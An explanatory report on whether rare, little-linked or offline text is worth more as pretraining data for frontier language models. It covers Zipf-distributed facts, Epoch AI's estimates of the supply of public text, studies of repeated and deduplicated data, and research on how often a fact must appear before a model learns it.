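# Rare and little-linked text as training data for frontier AI models

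## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

Large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. A fairly small number of popular facts and phrases appear there again and again, while a vast number of other facts appear only once or twice. Some AI researchers and commentators argue that as models absorb the common material, each additional page of it adds less, and text that records something seldom written down becomes worth more per word.

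The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appears on many thousands of pages, including travel guides, school essays and hotel listings. Suppose that a radio collector's personal website has the only written record of which capacitor tends to fail in a particular 1950s receiver, and that no other site links to that page. Training a model on the Eiffel Tower fact once more after ten thousand repetitions would bring no visible gain. Training it on the radio page might add something useful, provided that a developer collects the page, one reading is enough for the model to learn the fact, and someone eventually needs it.

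### How text reaches a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through a huge collection of text, called a corpus, and predicts what comes next at every point. The training software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, but most of its broad knowledge comes from pretraining. If the model learns the radio fact at all, it does so through a few small adjustments, which later adjustments from unrelated pages can undo.

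Models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname or drug name may take four or five.

Before pretraining, developers normally deduplicate the corpus, using software that finds copies and near-copies of documents and keeps one of each. If five hundred news sites reprint the same press release, it appears in the training data once or a few times. Deduplication doesn't remove documents that state the same fact in different words, so facts about the Eiffel Tower stay common however thoroughly a developer cleans the corpus.

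The web graph is the network of websites and the links between them. Sites with many incoming links are near its centre, and the radio collector's site is at the edge. Crawlers, the programs that gather pages for a corpus, find many pages by following links, so a site's position in the graph can affect whether its text ends up in a model's training data.

### Zipf's law

Zipf's law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised the observation that the second most common word in a large body of text appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. In general, the frequency of the item of rank *k* is proportional to 1/*k*. Researchers often assume that facts follow roughly the same pattern.

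Suppose there are a million facts and the rarest appears once. The fact of rank *k* then appears 1,000,000/*k* times, so the top fact appears a million times and the 1,000th appears a thousand times. All the facts together receive about 14.4 million mentions. The top 1,000 receive about 7.5 million of them, or 52%. The rarest half-million appear once or twice each and together receive less than 5%.

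If the corpus doubles with more text of the same kind, more than half of the new mentions go to a thousand facts that already appeared at least a thousand times each. The rarest half-million facts go from one or two mentions to between two and four. This is the intuition behind the claim, and its only assumption about AI is that a model stops gaining from a fact after enough repetitions. The exact percentages depend on how many facts there are, though, and nobody has a complete list to count. With a hundred million facts, the top thousand would receive 39% of the new mentions. Researchers usually estimate a fact's frequency by counting the documents that name both of the things it connects, such as "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris".

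*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the intuition. It gives the item of rank *i* a probability proportional to *i*^−*β*, where *β* is greater than 1. Among *N* training samples, item *i* then appears roughly *N*/*i*^*β* times, so it first appears when *N* reaches about *i*^*β*. The paper also assumes that only a share *π* of the samples is real. The rest is synthetic, meaning that another model generated it, and it contains no items beyond some rank *k*, because the usual ways of generating text discard improbable outputs.

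This gives two thresholds. Items up to rank *k* appear in both kinds of data, and the model has trained on them after about *k*^*β* samples. Items beyond rank *k* appear only in the real share, so the model starts to train on them after about *k*^*β*/*π* samples. With *β* = 1.5, *k* = 1,000 and one real sample in ten, the thresholds are about 32,000 and 316,000 samples. Progress plateaus between them, where more data brings almost no improvement. After the second threshold, the gains resume, and all of them come from the tail of the real data.

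Wang and colleagues observed this shape in an image-classification task and in a task of finding greatest common divisors, both very different from training a frontier model on web text. The plateau also depends on the synthetic data. When *π* is 1, meaning all the data is real, the two thresholds merge and the gains taper smoothly. The model therefore gives good reason to value real tail data in a corpus full of generated text, but weaker reason to think that adding ordinary web text no longer helps.

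### What "rare" can mean

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. People who make the case for rare text use the term for at least four different things.

Sometimes "rare" refers to a fact that few people have stated. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of rarity in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each quiz question and found that models answered better when the count was higher.

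"Rare" sometimes describes a document that exists in few copies. This kind of rarity concerns the wording and may have little to do with the content. A student's essay on the French Revolution may exist in one copy and contain nothing new. A press release about a small firm's new valve may appear on hundreds of sites that all draw on one source, and after deduplication its contents can become a singleton, a fact that appears exactly once in the corpus.

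A page can have few links whether or not its text is rare. No other site links to the radio collector's page, or to an abandoned shop page full of product descriptions copied from the manufacturer. A large online encyclopedia attracts many links, yet it has articles on villages that hardly any other site mentions.

Last, some text is missing from the open web altogether. *A Stargate for Data*, a newsletter essay by willdepue, describes know-how and undocumented procedures held inside organisations or in people's heads. Rarity depends on the corpus, so such text can be ordinary where it is produced. *The Long Tail* (kmrasmussen, 2025) gives the example of Corti, a Danish company that sells speech-recognition software for medicine. General models have trouble with medical terms because these are uncommon in web data, although doctors use them every day.

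These kinds of rarity overlap, and the radio page is rare in at least three ways, but evidence about one kind doesn't necessarily apply to another. Kandpal and colleagues showed that document counts matter for learning facts, but their result doesn't establish whether pages with few links are a good place to look for facts that appear in few documents.

### What "value" can mean

Researchers most often measure value as a drop in prediction error. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token, averaged over text it has not seen. A token given a one-in-two chance has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a one-in-a-hundred chance has a loss of 4.6. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) use this measure in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of about 10.8 in their set-up, and their best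 model on a small sample of raw web text reached 3.37.

Developers take test loss seriously. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood transcribes a conversation among the OpenAI staff who built that 2025 model, and one of them says lower test loss means greater intelligence. Their best test text was OpenAI's internal codebase, because they knew it was not on the web.

However, the tail barely affects an average over ordinary text. In the million-fact example, a model that had learned none of the rarest half-million facts would fail on fewer than 5% of the mentions, but it would lose half the marks on a quiz with one question per fact. How valuable rare text appears therefore depends on whether the test counts every mention or counts each fact once.

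Value measured by accuracy on tasks needs separate treatment from value measured by loss, because experiments on the two give different results. Mohri and colleagues found that, for large enough models with enough training, unfiltered web text gave a lower loss than any of five filtered versions. They also cite earlier work in which a quality filter may have raised benchmark scores without lowering the loss on good text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures accuracy on tasks. As the computing budget grew, the best policy on one collection of web text moved from keeping the top 3% to keeping the top 10%. On a second collection, the fitted trend pointed to keeping the top 30% at the largest budget. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes similar experiments across model sizes and training lengths, which showed no clear trend once the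 researchers allowed for noise. The evidence that less selective filtering works better at larger scale therefore looks stronger for loss than for accuracy. In any case, text that a filter ranks low need not be rare, and much of it is spam.

Price is a third meaning, and it can differ from the other two. The radio page costs a developer almost nothing, whatever a model learns from it, because a crawler can copy it. Hospital records and an expert's time cost money partly because someone can refuse to supply them. willdepue estimates that AI companies already pay data vendors roughly $7 billion a year and expects total spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Those figures show strong demand for data that developers cannot take for free, but they are very little evidence of what an obscure public page would add to a model.

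### The argument and the people on each side of it

Spelled out, the case for rare text needs four premises:

1. Common text has falling marginal value: each further batch of it improves a model less than the one before.
2. Models have not yet learned the tail.
3. They could learn it from text that exists, whether on the web or off it.
4. What the tail teaches matters for something people want models to do.

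The conclusion depends on all of them. For example, if the largest models have already learned most of what the tail contains, obscure pages have little left to add, even if common text no longer adds much either.

willdepue states the claim most directly, writing that as models improve "the value of the marginal dataset goes up, not down". The argument is that automating a whole job means covering its odd cases, so a dataset that adds one percentage point is worth far more when it takes a system from doing 99% of the work to doing all of it. This is an economic argument with no experiment behind it, and it concerns private and expert-made data much more than neglected websites. kmrasmussen reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that even a much better learning algorithm could not supply data that nobody has gathered, so someone has to gather it, and the people who contribute it should own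 a share of what results.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of models that match images to captions, supports the first premise. Keeping only the best-matched 10% of a 128-million-pair collection raised accuracy by 7.5% when training ran to 128 million samples. Past about 450 million samples, the unfiltered collection gave better results, because the model had by then seen each of the best-matched pairs some 32 times and was learning less from them than from worse pairs it had seen less often. Language models repeat their data far less than this, so the crossover may come much later for them. Still, in the conversation that Lockwood transcribed, the developers of GPT-4.5 said that computing power had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, and that with the new model they were in some respects "much more data bound".

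Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that generated text cannot replace real text from the tail. Suppose an item has a probability of one in *M*, and a developer draws *M* samples from a model to train the next one. The chance that the item never appears is about 37%, and once it is lost, no later generation can recover it. They conclude that developers need access to real human text where the tail matters. The damage in their language experiment, on a small model, was milder than in the theory, and was only minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data. *Technohybridism* (2026) also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that developers can avoid the collapse by adding generated text to real text instead of replacing it. This is a reason to keep real tail text, but it does not show that developers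 need more of it.

Model size complicates the second and third premises. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on facts with little support in the corpus. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment in which tasks were inserted into the training text at controlled rates. When a task appeared only once per training batch, the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another while the larger ones kept learning. This result supports the view that models can learn the tail, but it weakens the case for buying rare text, since a developer may get more of the tail out of the same corpus by building a bigger model.

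The strongest doubts concern the last premise. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, explained them in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds its general ability to solve problems. He said "You don't need or want the knowledge", and suggested that it may hold models back. His ideal is a small "cognitive core" that looks facts up. He conceded that a model needs some basic knowledge to think with, but nothing esoteric.

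Karpathy's best example, quoted by Simon Willison, is that the coding agents of that autumn handled standard code well but kept misreading an unusual project because they remembered the typical way of doing things too strongly. This could support either giving models less memory, as Karpathy wants, or adding more unusual code to the corpus. Obscure text might also help even if nobody wants its facts. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with scrambled word order to the training data, sufficiently large models predicted ordinary text better.

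Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in the Apple paper *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, share some of Karpathy's doubt. They write that most of the facts models memorise are "overly specific, and unnecessary for the intended use", such as Einstein's exact date of birth for a phone assistant. They still keep the rare facts, by training a small main model together with a large bank of extra parameters, sorted by topic, and loading only the relevant block for each question. On a test of the atomic numbers of chemical elements, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the elements that its corpus mentioned least. Adding memory about a tenth the size of the model raised that to 83%. The corpus already contained these rare facts, but the ordinary model lacked somewhere to store them.

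## How much unused public text is left, and what repeating old text is worth

The case for rare text would be weak if developers still had plenty of unused ordinary text. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that the largest training sets would reach the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032.

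### How Epoch AI reached 300 trillion

The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. They took an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and counted four bytes to a token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Their median is 510 trillion because they simulated the full range of each input instead of multiplying the middle values. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because nobody outside Google knows how big the index is.

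They then made two adjustments. The first lowers the estimate because much of the web is junk. They looked at filtering experiments, including one in which the best model used about 10% of the original crawl and the remaining text brought no benefit, and settled on a usable share of 10% to 40%. The second raises the estimate because a developer can train on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could increase the effective size of a corpus by a factor of 3 to 15, but they cut the upper figure to 5 because getting near 15 would take a wasteful number of passes.

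The middle values give 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens, which is the figure in the full paper. Epoch AI's summary gives the same estimate more roughly, as 300 trillion. Without the allowance for repetition, the total is only about 100 trillion, which is the more useful number for judging whether new text is running out. Roughly three quarters of the 400 trillion comes from reading the same pages again.

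The dates come from comparing this stock with the growth of training sets. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives about 330 trillion, which puts the median date at 2028. The full projection also includes a slower path limited by computing power. Many developers "overtrain", using more text per parameter so that the finished model is smaller and cheaper to run. With fivefold overtraining, the date moves to 2027.

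This forecast has already changed once. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Though nobody had found more text, the group revised the date because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections of books and papers, and that models could train on the same text more than once with little loss. A better or worse filter could move the date again.

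### Training sets since the forecast

If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens, the largest in mid-2026 would have held close to 60 trillion. The sizes companies have disclosed are somewhat lower. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives up to 40 trillion for Llama 4, Meta's 2025 family of models. The technical report for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 3.55 trillion in a later stage focused on science, mathematics and code. In July 2026, as Willison noted, the start-up Thinking Machines reported 45 trillion for its Inkling model, a count that includes images, audio and video.

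Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, so growth to Inkling's 45 trillion was about 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030. At the older pace of 2.4-fold a year, they would reach it in late 2028. Both dates are inside Epoch AI's interval, so the disclosures are consistent with the forecast but are a weak test of it. They also leave out the most important models. Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, and Epoch AI had to omit GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from its data because OpenAI and Google had not published their training set sizes. Token counts may also include repeats, in which case they overstate how much different text a model was trained on.

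According to the passage of Microsoft's report that Willison quotes, the company crawled about 1.2 trillion pages, nearly five times Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's index. Filters, including a block list for adult and pirated material, cut these to 794 billion. At Epoch AI's average page length, those pages would hold some 1,400 trillion tokens, while Microsoft pretrained on 30 trillion from all sources combined. Many of the crawled pages are presumably copies or junk, and the company may have had good text left over, but in either case the number of pages it could find did not limit its training data.

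Recent papers disagree about how much good public text is left. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, open by saying that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, call raw text abundant and good text scarce. Neither paper measures the supply. Epoch AI's estimate of 100 trillion tokens and the disclosed training sets suggest that developers have used perhaps a third to a half of the good text, but this range is very uncertain. New text won't arrive fast enough to change that share much. Epoch AI assumes that the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl statistics that show roughly linear growth, while the computing power for training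 grows exponentially.

### Sites that bar AI crawlers

Epoch AI's count includes text that its owners don't allow anyone to collect. A site can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, or forbid collection in its terms of service. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined some 14,000 web domains that feed widely used corpora, including C4, a cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl. They found that in a single year, new robots.txt rules had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of C4's tokens, and from 28% of the tokens on its most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4's tokens.

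The gap between 5% and 28% suggests that restrictions apply mainly to large, busy sites. Hobbyists with neglected homepages seldom edit robots.txt, so the rules may leave obscure text easier to collect than popular text.

Restrictions now also cover indirect routes to a site's text. In August 2025, after catching AI companies taking its posts from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, Reddit said it would stop the archive from indexing almost everything except Reddit's homepage, as Willison reported. A developer with an older crawl still has the older posts, so these rules mostly cut off new text. Their effect on the stock also depends on how many crawlers obey them. When a site refuses crawlers, paying is often the only lawful way left to get its text.

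### What a second reading is worth

Because so much of Epoch AI's 300 trillion is repetition, the estimate depends heavily on what repetition does for a model. Researchers call one complete reading of a corpus an epoch, or a pass. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens, and varied how often each model reread its text. They summed up the results in a formula for "effective data":

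D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens in the corpus, and *R* is the number of passes after the first. *D′* is the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model in a single pass. *R\** is a constant fitted to the experiments.

The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. If each pass loses a share δ of the previous pass's value, the total value of all the passes is a geometric series, and the repeats can never add more than (1 − δ)/δ times the value of the original corpus. This limit is *R\**. The formula is a smooth approximation to the series.

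Muennighoff and colleagues fitted *R\** at 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before it. With a corpus of one trillion tokens, four passes include three repeats, which are worth 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 2.73 trillion fresh tokens. Training on four trillion tokens therefore gives the model the benefit of 3.73 trillion fresh ones. A hundred passes give the benefit of 16.4 trillion, and a thousand passes give about the same.

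The constant is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The 15.39 comes from a fit in which extra parameters also lose value when the corpus is too small for them. When the same researchers let only the repeated data lose value, they got an *R\** of 2.92, with a slightly worse fit to the same 182 training runs. The table shows the effective data, as a multiple of the original corpus, for both values.

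| Passes | R\* = 15.39 | R\* = 2.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 2.87 |
| 16 | 10.58 | 3.90 |
| 100 | 16.36 | 3.92 |

The two columns are nearly equal at two passes but differ fourfold at a hundred, which is probably where Epoch AI's range of 3 to 15 comes from.

Newer work supports the lower column. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of several sizes on fresh text to get a curve of loss against data, then used that curve, rather than a fitted law, to measure the value of repeats. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, but the value fell quickly after that. At ordinary training budgets, up to about 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones by the fourth or fifth pass. Five passes, with the four repeats at half value, are worth three times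 the original corpus. The 2023 formula gives 4.5 times with the larger constant and 3.2 times with the smaller. If threefold is right, Epoch AI's middle figure falls from about 400 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion.

This is consistent with the best-known finding of the 2023 paper, that up to four passes over the same text raise loss very little compared with training on new text. Loss falls very slowly as data grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the amount of text. The largest model in the paper, with 8.7 billion parameters, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Under the paper's fitted law, a single-pass model trained on about a sixth less data would also have a loss 0.5% higher. Whether losing that sixth is negligible depends on how hard the missing text would be to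 get.

### When rereading does harm

In the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, although real models do get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through training in runs with 44 passes, and left most such runs out of the fit. Lovelace and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 runs and found that the underlying law, before any adjustment for repetition, explained only 71% of the variation among runs that made one pass through their text. Its constants came from another team's models, and refitting them raised that figure to 99%. The adjustments for repetition and extra parameters had partly been compensating for the poorly fitting constants.

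Their alternative treats a repeated token as fully useful and adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which is when a model learns the particular text instead of the general pattern. In its simplest form the penalty is *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with every repeat, and grows faster for larger models and smaller corpora.

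Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model each law predicted would be best for the same computing budget and the same 500 million unique tokens. For the 2023 law, this was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data. For theirs, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which did better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 against 19.3. They also cut the penalty for repetition by about 70% by using much stronger weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training. Developers can therefore reduce the damage from repetition by changing how they train.

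Model size matters for frontier developers because their models have grown faster than the supply of text. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one of 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at about four for web text. Twelve passes over computer code produced worse models than one pass did, while twelve passes over web pages still helped.

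All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. Chai and Xiong fitted the number of passes at which repeats fall to half value as 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24. Microsoft's model was trained on about 30 tokens for each of its trillion parameters, which gives six passes. Only 35 billion of those parameters are active at a time, and counting just those gives 14. The largest model used for the fit had 361 million parameters, so both estimates are long extrapolations.

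### Repeating a small part of the corpus

Developers often repeat some text much more than the rest. Repetition is the obvious way to give more weight to a small, valuable collection, such as mathematics or text in a language with few speakers. Developers would be tempted to repeat rare text too.

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the training data a hundred times, so that it filled about a tenth of the training run. This made the model markedly worse at predicting other text, and they expressed the effect as a loss of effective model size.

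Chudnovsky and colleagues reran the experiment in 2026 with training budgets closer to current practice. In each run 90% of the tokens were new, and the other 10% came from a small pool of repeated documents. The loss was worst at intermediate repeat counts. With few repeats the pool is large and nearly as good as fresh text, and with thousands of repeats the pool is so small that the model seems to memorise it with little harm to its performance. For a model of 344 million parameters, the worst point was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. At that point the model did no better than one trained without repeats on 67% of the computing power. For a model a tenth the size, the worst point was about 1,400 repeats. Repetition does the most harm to larger models at lower repeat counts, which is a problem for anyone planning to get more training out of a small collection by repeating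 it, though the experiment used only exact copies.

Repetition also makes it harder to measure what a scarce source is worth. Developers usually choose a mixture of sources by testing candidates on small models in short runs. The full run needs far more tokens, so a source used once in the test may be repeated many times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a reason why small tests pick the wrong mixture, and finds that matching the number of repeats in the test to the full run largely fixes the problem. A scarce source may therefore look excellent in a small test because the test measures the benefit of a first pass, while most passes in the full run are repeats.

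Deduplication aims to remove accidental repeats. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one without near-duplicate documents and one without repeated strings of 50 tokens. Both kinds of deduplication made the models less likely to reproduce training text word for word, and Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) confirmed the effect in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. It is less clear that deduplication makes models more capable. Muennighoff and colleagues say it lowered prediction error in the 2021 work, but it didn't help in their own test on 19 language tasks. Their deduplicated corpus was so small that they had to go through it four times in training.

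### Copies in different words

Kazdan and colleagues tested whether reworded copies that survive deduplication affect a model as different texts would. They translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German, and compared how training on the original and on the translation would change a model's parameters. The two changes had little in common in weak models but pointed in increasingly similar directions in stronger ones, so training on the translation became more like training on the original again.

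They also measured how close in meaning each of about 190 million educational web documents was to its nearest neighbour, in samples of growing size. The gap shrank slowly and predictably up to about a million documents, but much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of AI-generated rewrites, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the size, which suggests that rewriting documents may stretch the supply less than developers hope.

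Of all the evidence on repetition, this comes closest to supporting the claim that common text loses value as models improve. It implies that the stock of public text is smaller for a strong model than for a weak one, and that Epoch AI's token count overstates that stock. But Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to treat paraphrases as copies, so they used exact copies instead and called this a worst case. Similar adjustments suggest redundancy but don't establish how much a frontier model still gains from the thousandth paraphrase of a text.

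These results also don't show that rare text becomes more valuable as common text loses value. The experiments on repeated passes compare pages the model has already trained on with new pages from the same crawl, which mostly put familiar material in new words. A new page like that helps more than a fifth pass over an old one, but so would an ordinary news story. Each addition of ordinary new text also helps less as the corpus grows. Under the scaling law that Muennighoff and colleagues used, doubling a corpus with entirely new text removes about 22% of the part of the loss that comes from limited data, and removing 22% of the remainder takes another doubling.

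Most of these experiments also measure average prediction error, which facts that appear only once barely affect. A second pass over old text could be worth 0.95 of fresh text on that measure and still have a quite different effect on what the model learns about rare facts, because it repeats every fact that appeared once, while fresh text adds new ones and repeats few of the old ones. To find out whether rare text is worth more than other unused text, researchers would have to keep the amount of new text fixed, vary how rare its contents are, and test the models on the rare material itself.

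## How often a fact must appear before a model learns it

Many researchers have counted how often a corpus states a fact, then asked a model trained on that corpus a question that depends on that fact. Models mostly fail on facts that appear only a few times.

### Why one mention teaches so little

Each pretraining step adjusts the model's parameters using a whole batch of text. For Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public, a batch held about two million tokens. A twenty-token sentence is a hundred-thousandth of such a batch, so it has very little influence on the adjustment. A fact that appears only once has this small influence a single time, whereas one that appears a thousand times has it a thousand times, in roughly the same direction.

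The model then partly forgets the fact as it trains on later text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then slower and slower. Forgetting was also faster with smaller batches.

Models do memorise some rare text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models can reproduce word for word. They compared the direction in which each passage pushes the model's parameters with the direction in which the rest of the training data does. Memorised passages that appeared more than five times met steady opposition from other text, so they probably needed the repeats to counteract it. Those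 that appeared five times or fewer met almost none, apparently because they were stored in a part of the model that other text left alone. However, the researchers chose only passages they knew the model had memorised, so the result doesn't show how many rare passages are retained this way.

A model can also remove much of its prediction error on a rare fact without learning the fact. Suppose an obituary gives a person's birthday, and treat the date as a single token. Guessing at random among all tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. A model that has learned only that a date comes next can spread its probability over 365 days, which lowers the loss to 5.9. It can learn to do that from any birthday in the corpus, but it can learn this person's birthday only from the obituary. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, learning this one date would lower the average loss by less than a trillionth.

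Badhe and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model predicts that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant because that is the most likely guess. Their survey also describes reasons a model may fail to give a rare fact that are unrelated to how often the fact appeared. Rare names are split into several tokens, which makes them harder to learn as units. Later training that rewards cautious answers can teach a model to avoid obscure questions. When a model writes its answer, the software often discards improbable tokens, which may include the correct answer to an obscure question.

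### Counting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2022. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software counted documents as relevant if they mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were. But when the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may include only about three that state the fact.

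People who could look at the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do badly on rare facts simply because the questions are harder. To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice on C4, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had many relevant documents but barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too. This is direct evidence that, for a model of that size tested on quiz questions, a handful of rare documents added almost nothing.

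Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that adding ordinary text would help. They compared five corpora collected by different groups and found that questions with few relevant documents in one corpus usually had few in the others (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97). Adding another general collection therefore mostly repeats what the first one covers. This supports seeking out obscure text on purpose, though it doesn't show that a model would learn from that text.

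Two studies from 2025 trained small models on English Wikipedia, which allowed a more careful count of mentions. *From Data to Knowledge*, by Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, trained eight models of four designs on the same five billion tokens and gave them a multiple-choice test. The models scored 26% to 33% on facts that matched fewer than 1,024 sentences in the corpus, and 79% to 89% on more frequent facts. Roughly doubling a model's size added two to four percentage points on the rarer facts and made no consistent difference on the frequent ones.

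Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found nearly the opposite. Their larger models did better than their smaller ones on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts. The two studies set different cutoffs between rare and frequent facts, which explains part of the disagreement. The other study also used multiple-choice questions, which can reward partial knowledge, while the LMEnt models had to produce the answer themselves. In both studies the largest model had a billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

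The number of mentions a model needs also depends on the rest of the corpus. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rare words instead of rare facts, comparing models trained on 10 million words with models of the same size trained on 100 million. The models trained on the larger corpus learned a word better even when it appeared equally often in both, presumably because they interpreted the surrounding sentences better.

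### Trading model size against frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex research database, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online databases, and another AI model judged whether the reference was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

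Four people checked the scoring by rating 288 of the references, and SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that the service had failed to confirm, so it passed no fakes. Each of those 17 references had at least one wrong detail. Smith co-founded the service, but the other authors did the checking and left Smith's ratings out of the reported agreement.

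The formula they fitted is:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula is based on the idea that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference.

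Smith and colleagues fitted the curve to 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. It explained 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone explained 42%, and topic frequency added 18 percentage points. Much of the rest reflects differences in training, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by as much as 0.23.

The table shows what the formula predicts.

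| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 100 billion | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 400 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Near the middle of the curve, quality rises almost linearly with the logarithm of each quantity. Smith and colleagues give a slope of 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters, measured on Meta's Llama models, and 0.080 for each tenfold increase in works on the topic, measured across all the model families. Matching the gain from a tenfold larger model would therefore take 0.224/0.080 = 2.8 tenfold increases in text on the topic, or about 630 times as much. The constants of the S-curve give 1.48/0.46 = 3.2 tenfold increases, or about 1,650 times as much. Ten times as much text on a topic raises quality about as much as making the model a little more than twice as large.

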